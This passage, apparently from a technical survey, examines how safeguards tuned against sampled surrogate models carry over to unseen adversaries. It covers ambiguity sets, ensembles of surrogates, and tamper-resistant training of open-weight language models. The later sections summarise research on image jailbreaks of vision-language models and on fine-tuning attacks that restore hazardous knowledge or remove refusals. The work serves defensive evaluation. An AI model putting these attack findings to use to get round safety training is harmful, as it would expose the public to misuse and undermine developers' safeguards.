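Gradients with respect to the input are also comparable across architectures. Suppose the defender moves a picture a small distance ε along the surrogate's gradient. If the adversary model's gradient is *g′* and the angle between the two gradients is θ, its loss changes by about

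$$\varepsilon\,\|g'\|\cos\theta.$$

In a linear approximation, a perturbation at 60 degrees to a model's gradient has half the effect of the best perturbation of the same size, and one at a right angle has no effect. Models with similar gradients therefore respond similarly to small perturbations. The approximation becomes less accurate for larger perturbations because the gradients change.

Face cloaks act on a network's feature space, so internal representations seem a natural basis for comparing networks. A sensible measure compares how two networks arrange the same photographs and ignores rotations of the whole space, which don't change the distances between photographs. But two networks that arrange ordinary photographs alike can still arrange cloaked ones differently, since a cloak may push a photograph in a direction in which ordinary photographs hardly vary.

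Training procedures are the only one of these that a defender can compare before the adversary model exists. The defender could count the settings that differ, or take the ratio of two learning rates. But similar procedures don't guarantee similar harm. Fine-tuning may fail to restore dangerous knowledge at one learning rate and succeed at a slightly higher one, and the defender can find this out only by running both.

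Disagreement on protected inputs is the distance with a proved link to harm, but measuring it requires access to the hidden model. No such link has been proved for the distance that can be measured without access.

### Leaving out one family at a time

A defender can get some evidence about η by leaving a known family of models out of tuning. The defender tunes a safeguard on the other families, then compares the harm from fresh models of those families with the harm from the family left out. The increase estimates how much more harm an adversary does with an unfamiliar kind of model. Repeating this for each family gives one increase per family, as in this invented example with four families and harm in percent.

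| Family left out | Harm from families used in tuning | Harm from family left out | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older convolutional networks | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| Newer convolutional networks | 11 | 18 | 7 |
| Transformers | 9 | 34 | 25 |
| Hybrids of the two | 12 | 20 | 8 |

Suppose the final safeguard, tuned on all four families, allows average harm of 13 on fresh models. The average rise is 11, but adding 11 would have been too little for transformers. Adding the largest rise, 25, gives an estimate of 38 for a fifth family. If only one adversary in five uses such a family, average harm is 13 + 0.2 × 25 = 18.

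Even the largest rise is a weak bound. If the fifth family is no more unusual than the other four, it has about a one in five chance of producing a larger rise than any of them. This figure is approximate because each test tunes on three families and the final safeguard on four. Reducing that chance to one in twenty would take 19 families. Testing a thousand more transformers would make the figure of 25 more precise, but transformers would still count as one family.

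The result also depends on how the defender divides the models into families. If the defender split the transformers into two families by developer, each test would leave some transformers in the tuning set, and the rise of 25 might almost disappear. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) face a similar problem with geographic data in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*. They use data from eastern California to predict house prices in the west, and discard the 30 percent of the data in between to make the two regions less alike. They set the level of robustness by holding out blocks of the eastern region. A defender could likewise discard models closely related to the family left out.

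Unequal rises across families suggest that one radius for all of them is too crude. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, divide the space of cases into regions and limit how far weight can move from each. A defender could set a small limit for weight from convolutional networks and a larger one for weight from transformers. A single Wasserstein ball limits only the total movement, so the worst-case distribution could use all of it in one region. Papagoudis and Boskos choose the limits by simulation to reach a target coverage rate over a chosen class of distributions, and leave finite-sample guarantees to later work.

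### Sources of unequal relevance

Surrogates may come from several sources, such as open-source face recognizers, general image networks and models described in a scraper's published papers. Pooling them weights each source by the number of models it contains. Rychener and colleagues instead draw a Wasserstein ball around each source, with a larger radius for a less relevant one, and keep only the distributions that lie in every ball. If the radii are right, adding a source can lower the robust value but never raise it. If no distribution lies in every ball, at least one radius is too small. The worst case is hard to compute when the numbers of sources and dimensions are both large, but manageable when either is small and fixed.

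Rychener and colleagues tested this on investment portfolios for Europe, the United States and the Pacific region, using a few monthly returns from one region to supplement data from another. They scored each portfolio by its Sharpe ratio, which is return relative to risk. They expected Europe and the United States to be informative about each other and the Pacific to be informative about neither. With ten months of European data, adding American data raised the ratio from 0.117 to 0.151. With ten months of Pacific data, adding European data lowered it from 0.047 to 0.035. Both results fit the expectation, but Pacific data also improved the European portfolios, from 0.112 to 0.126, and the American ones, from 0.088 to 0.113. The experiment had only ten runs per setting, so some of these differences may be noise. Still, expert judgment did not predict that Pacific data would help the other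 portfolios, and a defender who ranks surrogates by apparent similarity could likewise misjudge which ones are useful.

### What the adversary can afford

For released weights, it may be better to define the set by the resources an adversary has than by similarity to the surrogates. Tamirisa and colleagues limit their adversary to about 500 steps of fine-tuning, and a set could include every model that an adversary can make with a given amount of computing, data and skill. Such a set includes models that are very different from the surrogates but easy to make, like the average of two downloaded recognizers, and leaves out small variations that would take too many resources. Developers can also debate a budget in dollars or hours more easily than a radius of 0.3. They still have to search the set for its most harmful member and update the set as prices fall.

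Cost can also serve as the distance in a Wasserstein ball. The ordinary version limits the average spending needed to turn the surrogates into the adversaries, so a few adversaries can spend much more than the average. The version that Long and colleagues use limits the spending of each adversary, which suits a developer worried about one well-funded fine-tuner.

Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, prove a bound that fits this way of thinking, though their subject is predicting the paths of dynamical systems. In terms of safeguards, the argument has three steps:

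1. The defender hardens the safeguard against every model within a cost *R* of each surrogate. Suppose this fails for a share *v* of the surrogate population.
2. Suppose the adversaries are at an average cost μ from the surrogates. By Markov's inequality, at most a share μ/*R* of them are more than *R* away.
3. An adversary model that defeats the safeguard is either within *R* of a surrogate for which the hardening failed or more than *R* away from its surrogate. The failure rate is therefore at most *v* + μ/*R*.

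If a developer hardens against 500 extra steps beyond each sampled attack, and fine-tuners use 50 more steps on average, the shift adds at most 10 percentage points. Pantazis and Chong bound *v* with the scenario approach, which in their case requires a convex problem. The allowance for the shift doesn't require convexity, but it does require *R* to be large compared with μ, and the main difficulty is hardening over a large *R*.

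### Limiting the decline instead of the radius

Robust satisficing avoids the radius by asking what average harm the defender can tolerate. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, study the following problem, in which τ is the tolerable average, μ₀ the surrogate population and *d* a distance between populations:

$$\min_{x,\;k\ge0}\;k\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[h(x,m)]\;\le\;\tau+k\,d(\mu,\mu_0)\ \text{ for every }\mu.$$

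Harm may exceed τ when the population shifts, but by no more than *k* times the size of the shift. The method picks the safeguard with the smallest *k*, called its fragility. If harm has Lipschitz constant *L*, the smallest fragility is at most *L*.

In the invented table, the average harm from models A, B and C is 20 under safeguard P, 30 under Q and 25 under S. Suppose populations may also include model D, and let *d* be total variation. If the defender tolerates an average of 33, the fragilities are 45.5 for P, 2 for Q and 35.5 for S, so the defender picks Q. If the defender tolerates only 21, P is the only safeguard that qualifies, with a fragility of 63.5. The defender states a tolerable level of harm instead of guessing the size of the shift, but still has to choose a distance and know how much harm D does.

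Li, Xu and Zhan found satisficing less sensitive to its setting than distributionally robust optimization. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) explains when each does better. Satisficing can do better if the chosen radius is much smaller than the true shift. Once the radius covers the shift, the robust method does better, because its bound no longer contains a term for the shift, while the satisficing bound still contains *k* times the distance. If the radius is far too large, the robust method gets worse again because it is too conservative. A defender with good evidence about the shift should therefore use that evidence to set a radius, while one who is mostly guessing has a reason to prefer satisficing.

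### Contamination sets

Some defenders may find it easier to estimate how many adversaries are unusual than how unusual they are. A contamination set assumes that a share 1 − ε of adversaries resembles the surrogates and that the rest could be anything. Its robust value is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}[h(x,m)]+\varepsilon\,\sup_m h(x,m).$$

If one adversary in ten is unusual and D is the most harmful model possible, P's robust value over the contamination set is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 70 = 25. A total variation ball of the same size gives 26.5, because it also allows the least harmful models to become rarer. P beats Q up to a share of 2/9 in the contamination set and 1/6 in the ball.

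The supremum is the weak point. If some adversary defeats every safeguard completely, the last term is the same for all of them, and they are ranked by average harm on the surrogates. The last term then raises the harm the defender should expect without helping them choose a safeguard. Chen and colleagues have a worse version of this problem because their losses can be unbounded and the supremum infinite. They restrict the contamination to a region that contains most of the data and bound the remainder separately. They also can't estimate ε from the training data, for the same reason that a defender can't estimate η from the surrogates.

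### Do people choose sets because they are easy to solve?

Ease of computation affects which sets people use. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) lists it among the criteria for a good set, and Chen and colleagues explain the popularity of *f*-divergence and Wasserstein sets partly by their smooth objectives and clean dual forms. These properties are unrelated to how populations actually shift. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) calls the design of practically meaningful sets an open challenge.

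Results on real shifts give the criticism some support. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) cites an earlier finding that methods based on chi-squared, KL and Wasserstein sets were ineffective on real shifts in tabular data. In the housing experiment of Chen and colleagues, ordinary training had an average error of about $127,000 in the western region. Minimizing the average of the worst losses raised this to $130,000, though it did slightly better on the largest 2 percent of errors. A Wasserstein method lowered the average error to $123,000, and the contamination set proposed by Chen and colleagues lowered it to $107,000.

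Their experiment on classifying online comments is more informative about why some sets fail. They measured accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy out of 16, each defined by the identity a comment mentions and the comment's correct label.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.1 | 2.2 |
| Average of the worst losses | 83.5 | 23.0 |
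| Chi-squared set | 79.8 | 24.7 |
| Set of all mixtures of known groups | 77.0 | 45.6 |
| Mixtures of groups plus contamination | 82.8 | 51.6 |

The generic sets helped considerably, but the sets that used knowledge of the groups did about twice as well on the worst group. The contamination methods come from the same paper as the comparison, which is a reason for some caution about their lead. The advantage of using groups doesn't depend on those methods, and it is a reason to build ambiguity sets around model families when a defender knows them.

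It can be reasonable to choose an ambiguity set because it is easy to optimize over, since an exact worst case over a slightly wrong set may be more useful than a failed search over the right one. If the easy set contains the right one, its worst case is still a valid bound on the harm, though perhaps a loose one, whereas an incomplete search can understate the harm. The choice becomes a serious problem when the easy set leaves out the shift that matters, as a KL ball around the surrogates leaves out D.

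Researchers are also making richer sets easier to optimize over. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) uses generative models to produce the candidate distributions, to try to ease the tradeoff between expressiveness and tractability. A defender's generator, if trained only on surrogates, might produce plausible variations on them, but its training would give it no information about what the next architecture looks like.

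## When do ensembles of surrogates mislead?

Defenders usually guard against an unknown model by minimizing the average harm over several surrogates, and they add more surrogates for safety. This is simpler than choosing an ambiguity set. According to *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), ensemble methods typically give every surrogate the same weight.

The best argument for using an ensemble is that a perturbation tuned on one network can exploit a quirk of that network. In an average over 20 networks, a quirk unique to one affects only a twentieth of the total. Tuning therefore favors weaknesses that many of the networks share, and a new network may well share them too.

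Experiments on image classifiers support the argument. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tuned perturbations on convolutional networks and tested them on eight other models. With a standard method, the average share of images these models misclassified rose from 72.6 percent with four surrogates to 93.2 percent with 20. For the two transformers among the eight, the rates rose from 54.7 and 52.0 percent to 85.5 and 87.4 percent, although no transformer was among the surrogates. The gains shrank as the ensemble grew, and 20 surrogates needed five times the time and memory of four. Drawing a new random four from the 20 at each step kept time and memory use down, and the average still reached 88.4 percent.

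*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used up to 64 surrogates for a harder task, making a classifier give a particular wrong label. The success rate on architectures that were not among the surrogates grew with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps about as much as going from one to two. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) also reports higher success with more surrogates for every method it tested, on nine transformers and eight convolutional networks.

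*RAPID* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from a real safeguard, which alters an image generator's output so that rivals cannot easily distil the generator. Alterations tuned against a single surrogate transferred poorly to a distant family of image encoders, and tuning against an ensemble widened the coverage.

### Why more surrogates should help

*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theory of these results for adversarial examples, where the protector wants the classifier's loss to be high. Let *L*(*x*) be the average loss on a perturbed picture *x* over the whole population of classifiers, and *L̂*(*x*) the average over *N* surrogates. Let *x*\* be the permitted picture with the highest *L*, and let *x̂*, the picture the protector finds, be the one with the highest *L̂*. The transferability error,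 *L*(*x*\*) − *L*(*x̂*), is how much higher the average loss over the population would be if the protector could tune on the whole population instead of the surrogates.

This error is at most twice the largest gap between the two averages:

$$L(x^*)-L(\hat x)=\big[L(x^*)-\hat L(x^*)\big]+\big[\hat L(x^*)-\hat L(\hat x)\big]+\big[\hat L(\hat x)-L(\hat x)\big]\;\le\;2\sup_x\big|L(x)-\hat L(x)\big|.$$

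The middle bracket cannot be positive, because *x̂* has the highest *L̂*, and each of the other two is at most the largest gap. If the surrogates' average is within 0.05 of the population's for every permitted picture, the protector's picture scores within 0.1 of the best one on the population. Even the best picture may protect poorly, for instance if most networks in the population are hardened.

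Yao and colleagues then bound the gap with two terms. One measures complexity, meaning how easily a picture can be tailored to particular surrogates. It is large if, for almost every random split of the surrogates into two groups, some picture raises one group's loss and lowers the other's. The surrogates' average loss is then a poor guide to other models. For fully connected networks, the bound on this term falls as 1/√*N* and rises with the size of the networks' weights.

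The other term covers sampling error and the dependence between surrogates. If the surrogates are independent and the loss lies between 0 and 1, it equals

$$\sqrt{\frac{36}{N}\ln\frac{4\sqrt2}{\delta}}$$

at confidence 1 − δ. At 95 percent confidence, this term alone stays above 1 until *N* passes 170, and bringing it down to 0.1 takes about 17,000 surrogates. The theorem therefore explains why more surrogates should help but guarantees nothing for an ensemble of practical size. Dependence makes the term larger, and if the dependence grows in proportion to *N*, the term need not shrink to zero at all.

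For squared loss, the transferability error also splits into parts:

$$L(x^*)-L(x)=L(x^*)-\big(\bar f(x)-y\big)^2-\mathrm{Var}\big[f(x)\big].$$

Here *y* is the correct label, +1 or −1, *f(x)* is a classifier's score, and *f̄(x)* is the average score over the population. Yao and colleagues call the squared term vulnerability and the variance diversity. Both reduce the error, so they recommend surrogates that are strong and diverse, but note that one cannot maximize both at once.

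Variance can be a misleading objective. Suppose the correct label is +1 and two classifiers each give a perturbed picture a score of −1. Both are wrong, and the average squared loss is 4. Another picture gets scores of −3 and +1. The average score is still −1, so vulnerability is still 4, but the variance adds 4 and the average loss is 8. By this measure the second picture is twice as good an attack, even though one of the classifiers labels it correctly.

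To test the theory, Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on each of several image datasets. The networks covered every combination of six architectures, three transformations of the training images and three strengths of weight decay, which keeps weights small. The architectures were fully connected or convolutional, with one to three layers of that type. The target was a ResNet-18 trained on the same data, and attacks on it succeeded more often as the ensemble grew to 18 networks.

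However, they added the fully connected networks first and the convolutional ones afterwards. The ResNet-18 is also convolutional, so the later surrogates resembled the target more, and the experiment can't separate the effect of using more surrogates from the effect of using more similar ones. The experiment is also weak evidence that diversity helps, because on the CIFAR-10 photographs the variance was about 100 times smaller than the vulnerability and sometimes fell while success rose.

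The evidence on complexity is more direct. When Yao and colleagues capped the size of the surrogates' weights, classifiers averaged 92.1 percent accuracy on the perturbed pictures under the tightest cap, 77.9 percent under a moderate one and 80.5 percent under the loosest. Lower accuracy means a more effective perturbation, so moderately simple surrogates worked best.

### The target has to come from the same population

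The theory treats the surrogates and the target as draws from one distribution. Yao and colleagues extend it to other architectures by treating both as draws from a wider distribution, such as one over all classifiers with low error. A wide enough distribution will always include the target, but a defender who downloads ten convolutional networks has not sampled from it. If half of all accurate classifiers were transformers, ten random draws would all be convolutional only about once in a thousand tries. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their own models are not independent draws from one distribution, since all are public networks pretrained on the same ImageNet images.

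The factor-of-two bound still holds when the surrogates and the scrapers' models come from different populations, because its proof doesn't depend on where the surrogates came from. If *L* is the average over the models that scrapers actually use, the protector's picture still has a value of *L* within twice the largest gap of the best picture's. But the gap now includes the difference between the two populations, which does not depend on *N*.

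High variance among the surrogates' predictions is not evidence that any of them resembles the target. Suppose two surrogates' gradients with respect to a three-pixel picture point along (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so each surrogate is sensitive to a different pixel. If the target's gradient points along (0, 0, 1), a small perturbation built from the surrogates' gradients leaves the target's loss almost unchanged. The defender could add a hundred surrogates with gradients in the same plane, and they could disagree widely, but perturbations built from their gradients would still never change the third pixel. Similarly, networks that differ in depth and weight decay can disagree a great deal without any of them resembling a transformer.

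Choosing surrogates that differ from one another is still better than choosing them carelessly. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) starts with the two models whose gradients are least similar, then repeatedly adds the candidate least similar to its closest match among the models already chosen. This keeps near-copies out, but it can only choose from the candidate pool.

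### How an average goes wrong

Adding near-copies of surrogates to an ensemble can make a safeguard look better without changing it. If the defender in the invented table adds a near-copy of A and a near-copy of B, P's harms are 5, 5, 5, 5 and 50, and its average falls from 20 to 14. The worst case is still 50, and the unseen model D still does harm of 70. If the defender adds two near-copies of C instead, the averages are 32 for P, 30 for Q and 17 for S, so the defender picks S. The choice therefore depends on which kinds of model happen to have many downloadable versions.

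A surrogate that is easy to fool can also dominate the optimization. The usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that a classifier gives the correct label. Cutting *p* from 1 percent to 0.01 percent on a classifier that is already fooled adds 4.6 to the total loss. Cutting it from 60 to 40 percent on another adds only 0.4, even though that would change the answer if there were two possible labels. The gradient has the same bias. The derivative of the loss with respect to the classifier's score for the correct label has size 1 − *p*, which is 0.99 when *p* is 1 percent and 0.01 when *p* is 99 percent. If the two classifiers' scores are equally sensitive to the pixels, the fooled classifier's gradient is 99 times as large as the other's.

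Surrogates' gradients can also cancel out in large ensembles. Liu and colleagues found that, with a common averaging method, the gradients conflicted more as the ensemble grew, until the combined gradient approached zero. They suspect that ordinary networks' gradients point in nearly random directions. The average of *N* unit vectors at right angles to one another has length 1/√*N*, which is one eighth for 64 surrogates. Their logarithmic rule appeared only with methods that reduce this conflict, although plain averaging still improved somewhat as they added models.

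Surrogates with a shared lineage produce a subtler version of the near-copies problem. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested protected pictures on versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 of the image generator Stable Diffusion and reported that the protection generalizes well within that family. *Location Matters* (2026) tuned face protection on version 2.1 and scored how closely generated faces matched the real person, so lower scores mean better protection. The score was 0.07 on version 2.1 and 0.03 on version 1.5, but 0.56 on the larger SDXL. That eightfold rise from version 2.1 to SDXL casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that the protection does not overfit to its surrogate. A defender who had tested only versions 1.5 and 2.1 would have reported an average of 0.05.

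Averages also overstate a safeguard's effectiveness if they include the models used to tune it. The benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) includes a perturbation tuned on four convolutional networks. It fooled those four on 99.4 to 100 percent of pictures, a vision transformer on 32.2 percent, and a classifier that first cleans its input with a diffusion model on 20.6 percent. The reported average over all 13 models is 66.8 percent, but it falls to 52.2 percent without the four surrogates.

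### Effects that did not reach a new model

The clearest failure of ensembles involves vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, optimized images against three ensembles of eight such models each to make the models comply with harmful requests. Every image worked on all eight models in its ensemble and on none outside it. Optimizing against eight models took about as many steps as optimizing against one.

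Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image has too many adjustable values. If an optimizer can satisfy eight models as easily as one, the eight models hardly constrain the solution, and the optimizer can succeed without finding a weakness they share. The complexity term of Yao and colleagues describes this situation, in which an image can be tailored to particular surrogates.

More surrogates did help when they closely resembled the target. Schaeffer and colleagues used variants of one model that differed in a single detail of training. Transfer improved as the ensemble grew from one to two to eight, and eight gave nearly the maximum effect. But even an ensemble of eight failed against a variant trained in two stages instead of one, and few people would have guessed in advance that this detail would prevent transfer.

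These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, whose images also fooled commercial vision-language models of 2024. With 12 surrogates and a fairly large perturbation, 99 percent of GPT-4o's descriptions mentioned a cat that wasn't in the original picture, though for a car the rate was 52 percent. The results probably differ because the two groups wanted different effects. Making a picture look like a cat mostly requires changing features that many image encoders share, while making a model comply with a request depends on how it connects the picture to its language model. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that a better optimizer might have found images that transfer. Ensembles are therefore likely to be more useful for safeguards that disrupt how a model interprets an image than for ones that must steer its behavior.

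Similarity between surrogate and target matters for classifiers too. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 attacks on ImageNet classifiers, many of them hardened by training on perturbed pictures. One of the strongest transfer methods fooled an ordinary classifier 87.39 percent of the time, but fooled one hardened by a 2020 method only 2.17 percent. Using hardened surrogates, which better match hardened targets, raised success by an average of 6.49 percentage points. Against the most robust models, one attack's success rate rose about tenfold, from 1.26 to 12.55 percent, though most attempts still failed.

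But a more robust surrogate isn't always better. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 hardened classifiers by robustness and found no consistent relation between a surrogate's rank and how well perturbations transferred from it. Both findings could hold if hardened surrogates help because they resemble hardened targets, and further robustness adds little to that resemblance.

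Some of the encouraging results also come from lenient tests. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that a common test, which allows pixel changes of up to 16 out of 255 and counts any wrong label as a success, can overestimate transfer. Yang and colleagues used this test, so their 93.2 percent might be much lower for perturbations meant to go unnoticed by people. Liu and colleagues allowed half as much change in their main classifier tests and required a particular wrong label, so their results are stronger evidence that adding surrogates helps.

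### Alternatives to the average

A defender can keep the same surrogates and combine them differently. In the table below, A and B are convolutional networks and C is a transformer. Arrows show how values change after the defender adds a near-copy of A and a near-copy of B.

| Objective | P | Q | S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 20 → 14 | 30 | 25 → 29 | P |
| Worst member | 50 | 30 | 50 | Q |
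| Worst family | 50 | 30 | 35 | Q |
| Two-thirds quantile | 5 | 30 | 20 → 50 | P |

The worst-member rule gives a worst-case guarantee over the listed surrogates, and near-copies of a surrogate don't affect it. But the rule also leads to higher average harm, 30 instead of 20 in this case.

The worst-family rule averages within each family and then minimizes the highest of these averages:

$$\min_{x\in X}\;\max_{k}\;\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in\text{family }k}h(x,m_i).$$

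This is group distributionally robust optimization, which *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization via a Novel Notion* (2024) defines for any set of groups, each with its own distribution. It limits average harm however common each family becomes, provided that the mix within families stays the same. A family with 50 downloadable versions counts no more than a family with two. The defender has to decide what the families are, and a family's average can obscure a high level of harm from one of its models. For example, the highest family average for S is 35, even though model A does harm of 50.

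The quantile rule minimizes the harm level that a chosen share of the surrogates do not exceed. In the table the share is two thirds, so the rule leaves out C and selects P. It does not limit harm from surrogates beyond the quantile, and near-copies can sharply change the quantile, as they do for S. The rule suits a defender with many surrogates of doubtful relevance. With 20 surrogates and a 90 percent quantile, the two most harmful cannot affect the choice. But if those two are the only transformers, the rule leaves out the defender's most useful information.

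Learned weights are a compromise between the average and the worst member. Wang and colleagues used them in the experiment with four digit classifiers, where plain averaging neglected the two hard ones. The weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1, and the method solves

$$\min_{x\in X}\;\max_{w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,h(x,m_i)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(w_i-\frac1n\Big)^2.$$

A very large γ keeps the weights equal. Setting γ = 0 gives the worst-member rule, which puts all the weight on one model at a time and can make the optimization unstable. In the invented table, the method picks P if γ is above 67.5 and Q if it is below. In the digit experiment, the weight on one hard classifier rose to 0.45, then fell to 0.3 once the perturbation began to work on it. *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (2019) likewise found that learned weights greatly improved results on the hardest combination of model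 and image class.

The penalty is proportional to the chi-squared divergence from equal weights, so learned weights are a soft version of the chi-squared ball around the surrogates. Like the ball, they give no weight to D. The method also isn't proven to find the best safeguard for neural networks. A defender who can query the target can do better by choosing the weights based on its outputs. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* did this with 20 surrogates and needed about three queries per image.

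A single unrepresentative surrogate can distort the choice made by the worst-member rule, but only if it is harder to stop than the relevant surrogates. If every safeguard fails against it, differences of a point or two on that surrogate can decide which safeguard is chosen, as happened with model E earlier. An obsolete network that every safeguard stops easily doesn't affect the maximum. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) and *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) describe the same problem for groups of data on which no classifier can avoid errors, and both discuss minimizing regret instead.

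Regret doesn't help if the odd surrogate responds to one safeguard and not the others. Suppose the defender adds a recognizer that no scraper still uses, and it does harm of 10 under P and 60 under Q and S. P now has the lowest worst-case harm, 50 compared with 60 for the others, and the lowest worst-case regret, 45 compared with 50. The worst-family rule still picks Q if the defender counts the recognizer among the convolutional networks, because A and B dilute its effect, but it picks P if the defender gives the recognizer its own family.

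Someone therefore has to judge which surrogates are relevant, and it is safer to do so before tuning. After tuning, the surrogate that looks unrepresentative will often be the one the safeguard failed to stop. If a defender discards C as unrepresentative, only A and B remain, and P looks nearly perfect against them.

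## How have safeguards trained on sampled attackers fared against new ones?

Tamper-resistant training of open-weight models is a good test of tuning against surrogates. The developer can simulate fine-tuning attacks, train the weights to withstand them, and then test the model against attacks left out of training. Every attacker starts from the same published weights, so protection should carry over to new attacks more easily than between face recognizers with different architectures.

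### Training against simulated fine-tuners

In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues applied a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Meta. They began with an ordinary safeguard, which pushed the model's internal representations of hazardous text towards random vectors. This cut the model's accuracy on biosecurity questions to 27.3 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, but fine-tuning attacks raised it to an average of 61.6 percent.

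They then ran 750 rounds of training against simulated attackers. Each round works as follows:

1. A simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the current weights for 64 steps.
2. At several points along the way, the developer measures how well the copy resists learning, using hazardous text that the attacker did not train on.
3. The developer calculates which change to the copy's weights would make it resist better, and applies that change to the original weights. An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of the original weights through all 64 steps, which is too expensive, so the method treats the attack as a fixed shift.
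4. A second term keeps the model's predictions and internal representations of harmless text close to what they were.

The measure used in the second step matters a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues tried training the model to raise the attacker's loss, its error in predicting hazardous text. The model learned to raise the loss sharply in the attacker's first few steps, but the attacker quickly recovered. They had more success with entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next word, which training eventually kept high throughout the simulated attack.

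The sample of attackers was narrow. Training used six attackers in each of three domains (biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity), one for each combination of three choices of data and two learning rates. All six used the same optimizer and batch size and updated all of the model's weights. Points along an attacker's run also served as shorter attacks. This reduced the compute needed for training, but the added surrogates were far from independent.

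### From 64 steps in training to 500 in testing

The tests used 26 adversaries in biosecurity and 24 in each of the other domains. Each ran for 500 steps, almost eight times as long as the simulated attacks. The adversaries differed in data, optimizer, learning rate and batch size. Two in each domain used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table gives percent accuracy on the hazardous-knowledge questions, so lower is better for the developer.

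| Domain | No safeguard | Four other methods, after attack | TAR, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3–66.0 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3–47.5 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3–42.2 | 28.6 |

Protection learned from short attacks carried over to much longer ones, but it lowered accuracy on unrelated questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

But these figures are averages over a list of attacks. The biosecurity average would also be 35.2 percent if about six of the 26 attacks restored the full 70.5 percent and the rest left the model guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues report accuracy near chance for nearly all attacks, but weaker protection against parameter-efficient fine-tuning and some learning rates outside the training range. They attribute the weaker protection to the method's sensitivity to which attackers it samples in training.

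The test attacks were also not an independent sample. Tamirisa and colleagues added some of them after finding that they broke earlier versions of the safeguard. In one case they then added a similar attack to the training sample, which cut accuracy after that kind of attack from 58.7 to 29.7 percent and the average over all 26 from 44.9 to 35.2. Robust optimizers use the same loop of finding an attack that works and training against it. A developer can repair a known weakness this way, but the safeguard's results against an attack that guided the repair are no longer good evidence of how it would fare against attacks nobody has tried.

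Another overlap between training and test attackers was accidental. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that TAR's protection at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the fine-tuner's data, a property few people would have thought to include in an adversary model. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a fault in a software library, which had limited their tests to data orders that also occurred in training. After they fixed it, protection was consistent across orders for 500 steps but varied at 1,000.

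Qi and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on such safeguards in their current state. They advise researchers to limit their claims to narrow, well-defined threat models they have examined rigorously.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting hazardous knowledge. In the refusal tests, all five attacks used a dataset that was absent from training. After these attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9 percent of the time on the TAR model, compared with 72.5 percent on the original model. Before any fine-tuning, the TAR model was easier to misuse, with harmful prompts succeeding 31.4 percent of the time, compared with 14.7 percent on the original.

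### TamperBench

Independent tests of refusals were harsher. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models had additional safeguards, including TAR. For each model and kind of tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model's worst case exceeded 0.74.

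TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, but the protected model scored only 0.18 on the general knowledge test before any tampering, compared with about 0.45 for the original model. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, average harmfulness under malicious tampering fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and did not improve on the other two. These findings agree with TAR's weak results on refusals. They do not overturn its results on hazardous knowledge, because they concern willingness to answer harmful requests.

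Searching for the best attack also gives a very different picture from averaging over a fixed list. Suppose a safeguard fails against 5 percent of the settings a fine-tuner might use. A test on a few random settings would probably find no failure. But someone who tries 40 settings at random will find at least one failure with probability

$$1-0.95^{40}\approx 0.87,$$

and a search that learns from earlier tries may do better. The sampling bounds limit the chance that a single new adversary succeeds, which is too weak a guarantee against a fine-tuner who can keep trying in private.

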